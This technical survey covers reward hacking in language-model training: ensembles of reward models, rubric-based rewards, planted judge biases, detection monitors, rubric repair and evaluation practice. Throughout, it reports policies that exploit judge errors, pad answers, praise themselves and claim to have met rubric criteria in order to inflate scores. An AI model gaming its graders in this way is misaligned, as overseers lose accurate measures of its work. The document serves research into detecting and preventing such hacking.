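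Disagreement between reward models measures only the part of their error that they don't share. Its expected size is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J, which shrinks to zero as the errors become identical. Five scores of 5 could mean that the answer is excellent or that all five models made the same mistake, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. This is a serious problem for the variance rule, which treats unanimous scores as the most reliable.

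Real reward models do fail together. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit the scorer. The models preferred the good response 67.5% to 84.1% of the time on average. On pairs that tested hedge stripping, which removes qualifiers such as "probably", one model chose correctly only 21% of the time and another, from a different family, 40%. Size alone didn't help, as the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

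Combining such models still helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab compared every subset of five reward models, using them to choose among up to 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the reward overstated their quality. No combination rule did significantly better than the plain mean. But the test had 120 problems and only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between rules.

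One approach is to make the errors less alike. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO policies on separate parts of the preference data. Apart from a scaling correction, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it. If two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the final probabilities are about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree, because the method discards more candidate responses.

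Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of prompts and responses, the data only needs to cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO's guarantee requires it to cover every policy. Their method also improved on DPO for several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Splitting the data leaves less to train each reward model on, and Coste and colleagues found that reward models trained on less data were worse. Splitting also can't remove a bias shared by all the labels, such as annotators' preference for long answers.

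Shared mistakes therefore require outside evidence, such as new human labels or exact checks on some responses. A second reward model is a weak substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models as measures of quality and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so which responses counted as overrated depended heavily on which model was used as the measure. New labels can also be collected as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model in k equal rounds would raise the final reference score by β × d × log k, if α and β stay the same each round. Retraining would slow the decline without changing the ordinary selection effect, but they didn't test the prediction.

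### Does scoring several attributes help?

A single preference score can't show whether a response won because it was correct or because it was long. A reward model that scores these attributes separately might be harder to exploit, because the policy would have to do well on all of them. However, rating each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity takes people more work than choosing the better of two, so attribute datasets are smaller or rely on ratings from language models.

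Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, train both kinds of score together. Their method, SMORM, passes a response through one language model to get a list of numbers, or features, that represent it. One output layer turns the features into a preference score, and another turns them into attribute scores. Training minimises

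preference loss + squared error of the attribute scores

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs. The second compares the attribute scores with the ratings in a different dataset, which need not contain the same prompts. Both terms change the shared features, so the attribute ratings should help the preference score reflect more than one aspect of quality, and the larger preference dataset should make up for the shortage of ratings. After training, a developer can use the preference score, the average attribute score or the average of the two.

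To test how well reward models resist exploitation, Zhang and colleagues trained them on one collection of preferences and optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the reference score. Under PPO, the reference score fell when the policy was optimised against a reward model that separated only length from quality. Averaging two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, worked under PPO but did worse than the preference model alone in best-of-n sampling, apparently because the attribute model was weak. With SMORM, the reference score kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n sampling. SMORM's preference score alone did about as well as the average of its preference and attribute scores, which suggests that most of the benefit came from better features and not from having several scores to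 satisfy.

SMORM also improved accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses:

| Reward model | Trained alone | Trained with SMORM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, preference score, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, preference score, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B, attribute scores, 40,000 pairs | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, attribute scores, 400,000 pairs | 76.3 | 80.7 |

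The number of pairs refers to the preference data, which the attribute-only models didn't use. Their attribute data consisted of 20,000 human-rated examples in the smaller setting and 240,000 GPT-rated examples in the larger one.

In the best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter SMORM model beat a 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, by 89.0 to 88.8. Both used the same 20,000 attribute ratings, but SMORM also had 40,000 preference pairs, and the two started from different language models. The 0.2-point lead is effectively a tie, which is still impressive for a model a tenth of the size. The smaller model was better on ordinary chat and worse on safety and reasoning. A 340-billion-parameter model scored higher than both, at about 92.0. (The paper prints its average as 93.7, but the figures in that row seem to have shifted by one column.) RewardBench uses fixed pairs of responses,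 so these scores don't measure whether a policy trained against the reward model would exploit its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem as an explanation. It states that the average attribute score is always at least c times the preference score minus ε, where c and ε are constants. A response with a high preference score should therefore also have decent attribute scores. The proof assumes that the two kinds of score are positively related and that the features are bounded. But bounded features already keep both scores within a fixed range, so some ε would always make the inequality true. The theorem is useful only if ε is small, which it doesn't establish. It also covers only predicted attribute scores, which can be wrong in the same way as the model's preference score.

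SMORM computes all its attribute scores from the same features, so the scores resemble an ensemble with highly correlated errors. If the features miss a fabricated citation, the response may score well on both correctness and helpfulness. Even attributes that are each reasonable can combine badly. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as a property of the combined reward rather than of any single one. It occurs when every policy that maximises the total is worse, by the true standard, than some policy with a lower total. Separate attribute scores make it easier to see what the policy is gaining and losing, but the protection still depends on how accurate the scores are and how they combine.

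## Why do rewards built from many criteria get exploited?

A rubric extends the idea of separate scores, using anywhere from a handful to several dozen criteria for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Rubric rewards fail in two main ways. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters, so that even a perfect judge rewards a poor response.

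### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge marks the criterion as true of the response (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

reward = (sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / sum of all |w|

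Suppose someone asks about a headache, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | True of the response? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | 5 | No | 0 |
| Asks how long the headache has lasted | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests a suitable painkiller | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends rest and fluids | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Makes a false medical claim | −3 | No | 3 |

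The response earns 10 of 15 points, or 0.67. A response that lists only the warning signs and makes no false claims earns 0.53, although it contains the most important advice. If the judge accepted "see a doctor if you're worried" as a list of warning signs, the first response would score 1. That response could also be ten times as long without losing a point, because no criterion covers length.

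### When the judge credits criteria that aren't met

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to produce the reference score. On the original model's responses, the weak judge's verdicts differed from the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while the strong judge's differed on 8% in both fields.

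Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share rose similarly for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge.

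The share of errors among new credits can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more, because real improvement slows while the number of chance errors stays the same. The reference scores are clearer evidence of exploitation. With the weak judge, the panel's medical score levelled off at about 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

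The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size: the judge had accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Judges may therefore share errors, as reward models do. Shared errors would limit the method in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses two judges and leaves a response out of the update when their ratings are too far apart.

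A policy can also fool a judge by claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a science model that first learned from responses written to satisfy rubrics and was then trained with reinforcement learning. By step 600, a search for certain phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses for describing their own correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric. When the same judge regraded those responses with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

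### Planting a known bias in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a response shows a chosen habit, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the bonus and the ordinary score separately, so they could date the start of hacking to the step when the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score had grown and the habit was common among high-scoring responses.

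They trained Qwen3-4B with α = 0.5 on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions, with four different habits on each. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
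| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the habit in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, so a value below 1 means the habit was more common in failures. On each dataset, the policy found the bonus sooner when the habit was associated with success. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with trigger phrases in an exact checker. There were only six runs, but the two results support each other.

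Some habits also hurt the HealthBench score much more than others. Ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, while the bonus for certain words still left it at 44.4.

CHERRL is a tool for studying judge errors and testing ways to detect them, but it does not fix them. Wang and colleagues used it to test an agent that compares early and late responses in a training log without seeing the bonus. The agent's estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and off by 82 steps in the other. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test could not measure false alarms.

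### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Asking three leading models to regrade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample 10 responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how likely the policy is to write those same responses with and without the rubric in view:

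self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. For medical models of three sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the highest training reward.

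This signal helps with judge errors but not with omissions from the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy matches its own attempt to follow the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the policy had become worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel models also compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

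On a scale from 1 to 7, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. A stronger training judge reduces this damage but doesn't remove it. In a related comparison, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one.

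Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these rewards get exploited because of what their criteria cover. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

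Longer responses also contained more false claims. But for a given prompt, meeting more presence criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims, so the policy seems to make more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims. On HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is only correlational.

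The preference for the original model also depends on the priorities of the "rubric-free" judges, though these were reasonable. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several errors. The comparison included no human judges. Gupta and Joshi also describe a policy trained with reasoning judges that learned to fool the reference judge as well.

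A rubric can omit a very specific requirement. In a medical coding example from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a response used the code for an injury's external cause as the principal diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the response met all four criteria because the rubric only required the code to appear somewhere.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

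Missing criteria aren't the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the medical criteria fixed and changed only how they combined into a reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not part of training, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care:

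| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged together with one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights didn't help either, with appropriateness at 25.3. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, so other factors, including omissions, may have caused much of the rest.

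In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. With grouping, naming an item earned nothing. If the warning signs and the question about duration form one group in the headache example, the first response scores 0.47 instead of 0.67, and adding the warning signs would raise its score by 0.53 instead of 0.33.

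The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels that group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This targets omissions as well as trade-offs between criteria, but the appropriateness score reached only 36.8. Points from different groups still add up, so the policy earns more reward by writing more.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make shortcuts less reliable. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a policy that finds a cheap way to satisfy one can use it everywhere. At each training step, their method removes a random share of each prompt's criteria, keeps at least three and calculates the reward from the rest:

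reward = sum of w × g over kept criteria / sum of w over kept criteria

All the responses to a prompt must share the same subset within a step. Otherwise, identical responses could get different rewards. If the subset includes only the warning signs and the painkiller, the headache response scores 2/7, or 0.29. If it includes only the duration and rest, the same response scores 1. GRPO would treat that difference as a difference in quality. (These subsets have two criteria for simplicity.)

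Before normalisation, dropping criteria at random adds noise but doesn't change which response is ahead on average. Suppose one response leads another by 4 points because of a single criterion, and a third leads it by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than one heavily weighted shortcut. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

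Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three disappear 50% of the time.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference score, on benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics from those in training. Without dropout, the reference score rose and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, much as Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600:

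| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With 50% dropout, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected also fell from 37.3% to 29.5% for the 8B model on science. But dropout did not help the smallest model on medical prompts, and removing 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B model's medical score to 27.7.

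Dropout helps mostly by slowing the decline in scores after the peak. On medical prompts with the 8B model, the best scores were 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50% dropout. On science they were 67.5 and 69.8, both far above the late averages. A developer who can run the reference judge regularly would therefore gain much more by stopping near the peak than by adding dropout and continuing to train.

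Nearly all the results come from a single run each. The exception is the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, for which a second, weaker run scored 23.1, almost the same as without dropout. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of model and field, but the 2.8-point gain is over that second run. An earlier block-dropout run scored 1.1 points below the first ordinary-dropout run.

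Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) provide some independent support in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They tested ordinary dropout on Qwen3-4B and found that scores late in training were 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than with the full rubric on four benchmarks. They also found that criteria within the rubric interfered with each other, since the conciseness score fell as the total rose. Their method sorts criteria into a few broad dimensions, normalises each dimension separately and weights them equally, much like GDPO. It beat the better dropout setting by 1.4 to 4.8 points on three benchmarks and roughly matched it on HealthBench, where the training criteria were already more balanced.

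Equal weighting protects criteria that the rubric covers only lightly, but not those it omits. To cover omitted criteria, Xia and colleagues add the part of a general preference reward that the rubric scores don't predict. Dropout can't supply missing criteria either. It mainly addresses judge errors tied to particular criteria, and would probably do little against a shortcut that raises the score on every criterion, such as convincingly claiming to have met them all.

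### Why weighting by variance did worse

A method called POW3R does nearly the opposite of dropout. It gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ, because a criterion that every response meets can't help GRPO distinguish between them. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the adjustment depends on the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts within the group.

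In the medical test by Yang and colleagues, POW3R had a late reference score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unweighted rubric. It also had the highest share of wrongly credited criteria, at 42.2%. This is probably because a criterion's variance can rise whether the policy is learning a skill or a shortcut. When a shortcut spreads from 5% of responses to half of them, the standard deviation of the criterion it satisfies rises from 0.22 to 0.50. The criterion then gains weight just as the policy learns to exploit it. SAW and other variance-based weights have a similar problem with noisy rewards.

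The difference is small and comes from one run of a simplified version of the method. The original method balances categories of criteria and smooths the weights over time, but the dataset had no category labels, and the researchers recalculated the weights at every step without smoothing.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Language models write most training rubrics, and these rubrics often have gaps. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested model-written rubrics on tasks that can't be completed as stated, where an honest response has to admit this. On 45 selected tasks, even the rubrics from the best rubric-writing model rewarded a dishonest response 36% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain, because one rubric-writing model's result ranged from 33% to 76% when only the set-up of the model checking the responses changed.

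Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a poor response that should still satisfy every criterion.
2. The judge checks that it gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
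4. The judge checks that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there.

In one attack on a question about the capital of France, the response named Paris but placed it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the response got full marks until the repair added the missing fact. RubricArmor mainly addresses such omissions, but the same process can also tighten vague criteria, which may leave the judge less room to credit a loosely related answer.

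The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual responses.

The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it never led the next-best method by more than 1.6 points. They didn't track a reference score during training, so the somewhat better policies aren't direct evidence that reward hacking fell. The repairs also cover only defects that the attacker finds and the other models confirm, and a policy may find others over hundreds of training steps.

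## How are these methods evaluated, and what do the tests miss?

Many published gains from these methods are only a point or two. Differences that small can come from the choice of reference point, judge, checkpoint or random seed rather than from the method.

### Comparing Pareto fronts

Suppose method A trains two models, which score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) on accuracy and brevity, while method B trains one model that scores (0.6, 0.6). None of the three dominates another. One published rule, mentioned earlier, places the hypervolume's reference point 0.05 below the worst score on each objective. The table applies that rule, then repeats the calculation after two changes that leave the models exactly as they were:

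| Comparison | Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| With a third method that scores (0.05, 0.05) | (0, 0) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| A and B only, with every brevity score divided by 10 | (0.25, −0.02) | 0.030 | 0.028 |

B wins the first comparison and A wins the other two. Dividing a reward by 10 would normally shrink every hypervolume by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged, but here the margin stays at 0.05. A nonlinear change, such as replacing the average token count with the share of responses under a limit, can alter the ranking even if the reference point moves with it. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the reference point in advance, at the lowest scores anyone would accept, and publishing every point on the front.

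Lu, Wang and colleagues summarise each front by its average score on each objective, but warn that a better average does not guarantee Pareto optimality. In the example, B's average of (0.6, 0.6) beats A's (0.55, 0.55) on both objectives, but B dominates neither of A's models. An average can even fall when a front improves. If B also trained a model scoring (0.9, 0.1), its average brevity would drop from 0.6 to 0.35.

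The points on these methods' Pareto fronts are training checkpoints, and keeping only the best ones favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. If ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 83% and each is tested on a different set of 100 problems, the best score will be about 89% on average. Testing them all on the same problems reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

A front also shows a trade-off only if both scores can still vary. In tests with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, Lu, Wang and colleagues found that clarity quickly neared its maximum, so only two of the three objectives they compared still mattered.

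### Choosing who scores the result

A policy's score from the reward model it was trained on rises whether its responses improve or only exploit that model's errors. The Reddit summary test in the SAW experiments has this problem.

In one run reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. On the usual Elo scale, the later policy would win about 72% of comparisons against the earlier one when scored by the reward model, but only 15% when scored by the reference judge. The paper describes this as a divergence between two scorers, not proof that people would find the responses worse.

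Training reward can be a poor guide to later accuracy, even when the checker is accurate. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing mathematics problems for training. The selection with the lowest final reward (0.265) produced the best scores on two benchmarks, and training reward and later accuracy had a correlation of −0.18 across all runs. A high reward may only mean that the training problems were easy.

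An independent judge helps because errors peculiar to the training reward no longer count as gains. Researchers should choose one from a different model family and keep it out of training, tuning and checkpoint selection, or they begin to optimise for its errors too. It still can't detect an error it shares with the training judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy mentioned earlier that fooled its reference judge won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Human ratings of a small blind sample would give some idea of how far to trust the judge.

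Exact scoring also depends on how a program extracts the final answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this choice can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, more than most of the differences between methods in the earlier tables.

### Four kinds of noise test

Researchers study reward errors in four main ways, and each answers a different question:

| Test | What researchers control | What it can show | What it leaves out |
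|---|---|---|---|
| Injected flips | The rate of random errors | How much a known J slows learning | Exploitation |
| Wrong labels | Which answer keys are wrong, and how | Harm from an error that repeats whenever the question appears | Shortcuts that work on every question |
| Planted triggers | The feature that earns a false reward | Whether and when the policy exploits a known flaw | How common such flaws are |
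| Naturally faulty checkers | Only the choice of checker | The damage a real checker does | Which of its errors did the damage |

Injected flips are easy to repeat, but real errors rarely look like them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. By the earlier ensemble formula, eight errors with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

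Real error rates also change with the policy. In another study Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a verifier with no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A constant flip rate cannot reproduce either pattern. These figures come from fixed models, but Gupta and Joshi also cite studies in which learned verifiers lost accuracy as the policy changed during reinforcement learning. They call such drift a hypothesis for checkers that compare responses with a trusted answer.

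A natural checker includes all of these complications, so it is the best way to measure practical harm, but it also makes the causes of that harm hardest to identify. Adding an exact checker that is not used in training helps researchers identify the causes, because they can then classify each wrong reward.

Some controls test whether the reward's content matters. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained models to predict what they would observe next and tested them on household tasks in a text-based game. The control shuffled the rewards within each group, so the model received the same rewards for the wrong predictions. In one set-up, shuffling lowered success on the first attempt by 8.87% when the prediction targets were correct and by 2.82% when they were deliberately mismatched. Even the mismatched targets therefore taught the model something useful, and anyone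 who treated them as pure noise would have misread the result.

### A protocol for reporting

To make studies easier to compare, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the following:

| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage; how finely it judges and its output limit; separately, the grader used for evaluation |
| Verifier error | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; the structure of the errors, with the two kinds tested separately; attacks on model-based verifiers; the share of invalid responses |
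| Training | An exact reward alongside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; success over several attempts as well as one; seeds or variance; no reliance on entropy (the variety of the policy's outputs) as a sign of health |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines with random and format rewards; benchmarks newer than the model, plus a contamination check; results by problem and category |
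| Training without labels | How often the reward is correct, as well as how often the generated label is |
| Data and release | Checked reference labels; example responses filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

Results on individual problems matter because averages can hide losses. In one study of models that learned from their own answers, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Testing with several attempts can reveal a similar loss. A model trained on its own wrong answers did worse than the untrained model when both had more than one attempt.

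Label accuracy and reward accuracy can also differ a lot. When the policy's most common answer served as the label, 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong response rarely matched the wrong label, so it usually received the correct reward, zero.

The protocol was designed for a single verifier. With several rewards, readers would also need to know each reward's weight and scale, whether the rewards were summed before or after normalising, the separate score for each objective, and how often errors in different rewards occur together.

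### How many runs a small gain needs

Two runs of the same method with different random seeds rarely finish with the same score. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level,

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / true gain)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a gain of half a point takes about 64. If the standard deviation is 2 points, these numbers rise to 64 and 256. Five runs of each method, as in the GDPO tool-calling test, are enough to reliably detect only gains of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. Most of the studies discussed so far used fewer runs.

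The real spread between runs is often unknown. Two pairs of runs described earlier, which should have been equivalent, differed by 1.8 and 3.7 points. Those gaps imply standard deviations of about 1.3 and 2.6 points, but an estimate from a single pair is very rough. Repeated runs are also needed to detect failures that occur only in some runs. If half of all runs collapse, as 5 of 10 did with one real judge, a set of three runs will show no collapse 12.5% of the time.

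Extra training runs can't make up for a small test set. Comparing two models on the same problems helps, because only the problems where their results differ matter. Suppose a new model gains 2 points on 500 problems. If it solves 30 problems the old model missed but fails 20 the old model solved, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time. If it solves 10 new problems and loses none, chance would produce such a gap only 0.2% of the time.

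The study of household tasks used this method, known as McNemar's test, and corrected for multiple comparisons. All four declines it found in success over 64 attempts were significant. The test accounts for chance in which problems were chosen but not for chance differences between training runs, so it can't replace repeated runs.

### When to measure

Reporting only the final score or only the best checkpoint doesn't show how far a model declined after its peak. Most of the benefit of Rubric Dropout, for example, came late in training, so comparing only peak scores would have missed it.

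The stopping point of training can also change how methods compare. In one experiment in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), the paper's own method, P3O, kept its benchmark performance between iterations 15 and 30, while GRPO's fell sharply and ended below the untrained model's. A study that stopped at iteration 15 would have reported a much smaller difference.

In another experiment from that paper, P3O beat the average of three runs of the GRPO baseline with different clipping limits, but the best of the three beat P3O on every benchmark. The average is a fair measure of how sensitive GRPO is to clipping, but a poor one of how well it can perform when tuned.

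### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model without training a policy on every candidate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench's pairs of responses with sets of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50% on most of the test. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users.

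Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an average of 96.0 on a rival benchmark, RM-Bench, for a version of the same model trained on more data, so RM-Bench has little room left to measure improvement. RewardBench 2 remains in wide use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database holds results for 188 models and lists RewardBench 2 as not saturated.

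Claims of progress on this benchmark still need care. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports a score of 55.0 on precise instructions, compared with 41.9 for the next-best model in its table, but the Skywork model had already scored 66.3. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the questions with several good answers and sets aside 500 other cases, so its averages aren't comparable with those on the full benchmark.

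Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one for long documents and another for individual users' preferences, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on research reports.

Whether a reward model's high benchmark score leads to a better policy depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. This selection task is close to what the benchmark measures, since the reward model chooses from a fixed list in both cases.

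The results were different for reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, the low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built on a different model from the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise copying the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. They report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the results don't show which reward models the policy would eventually exploit.

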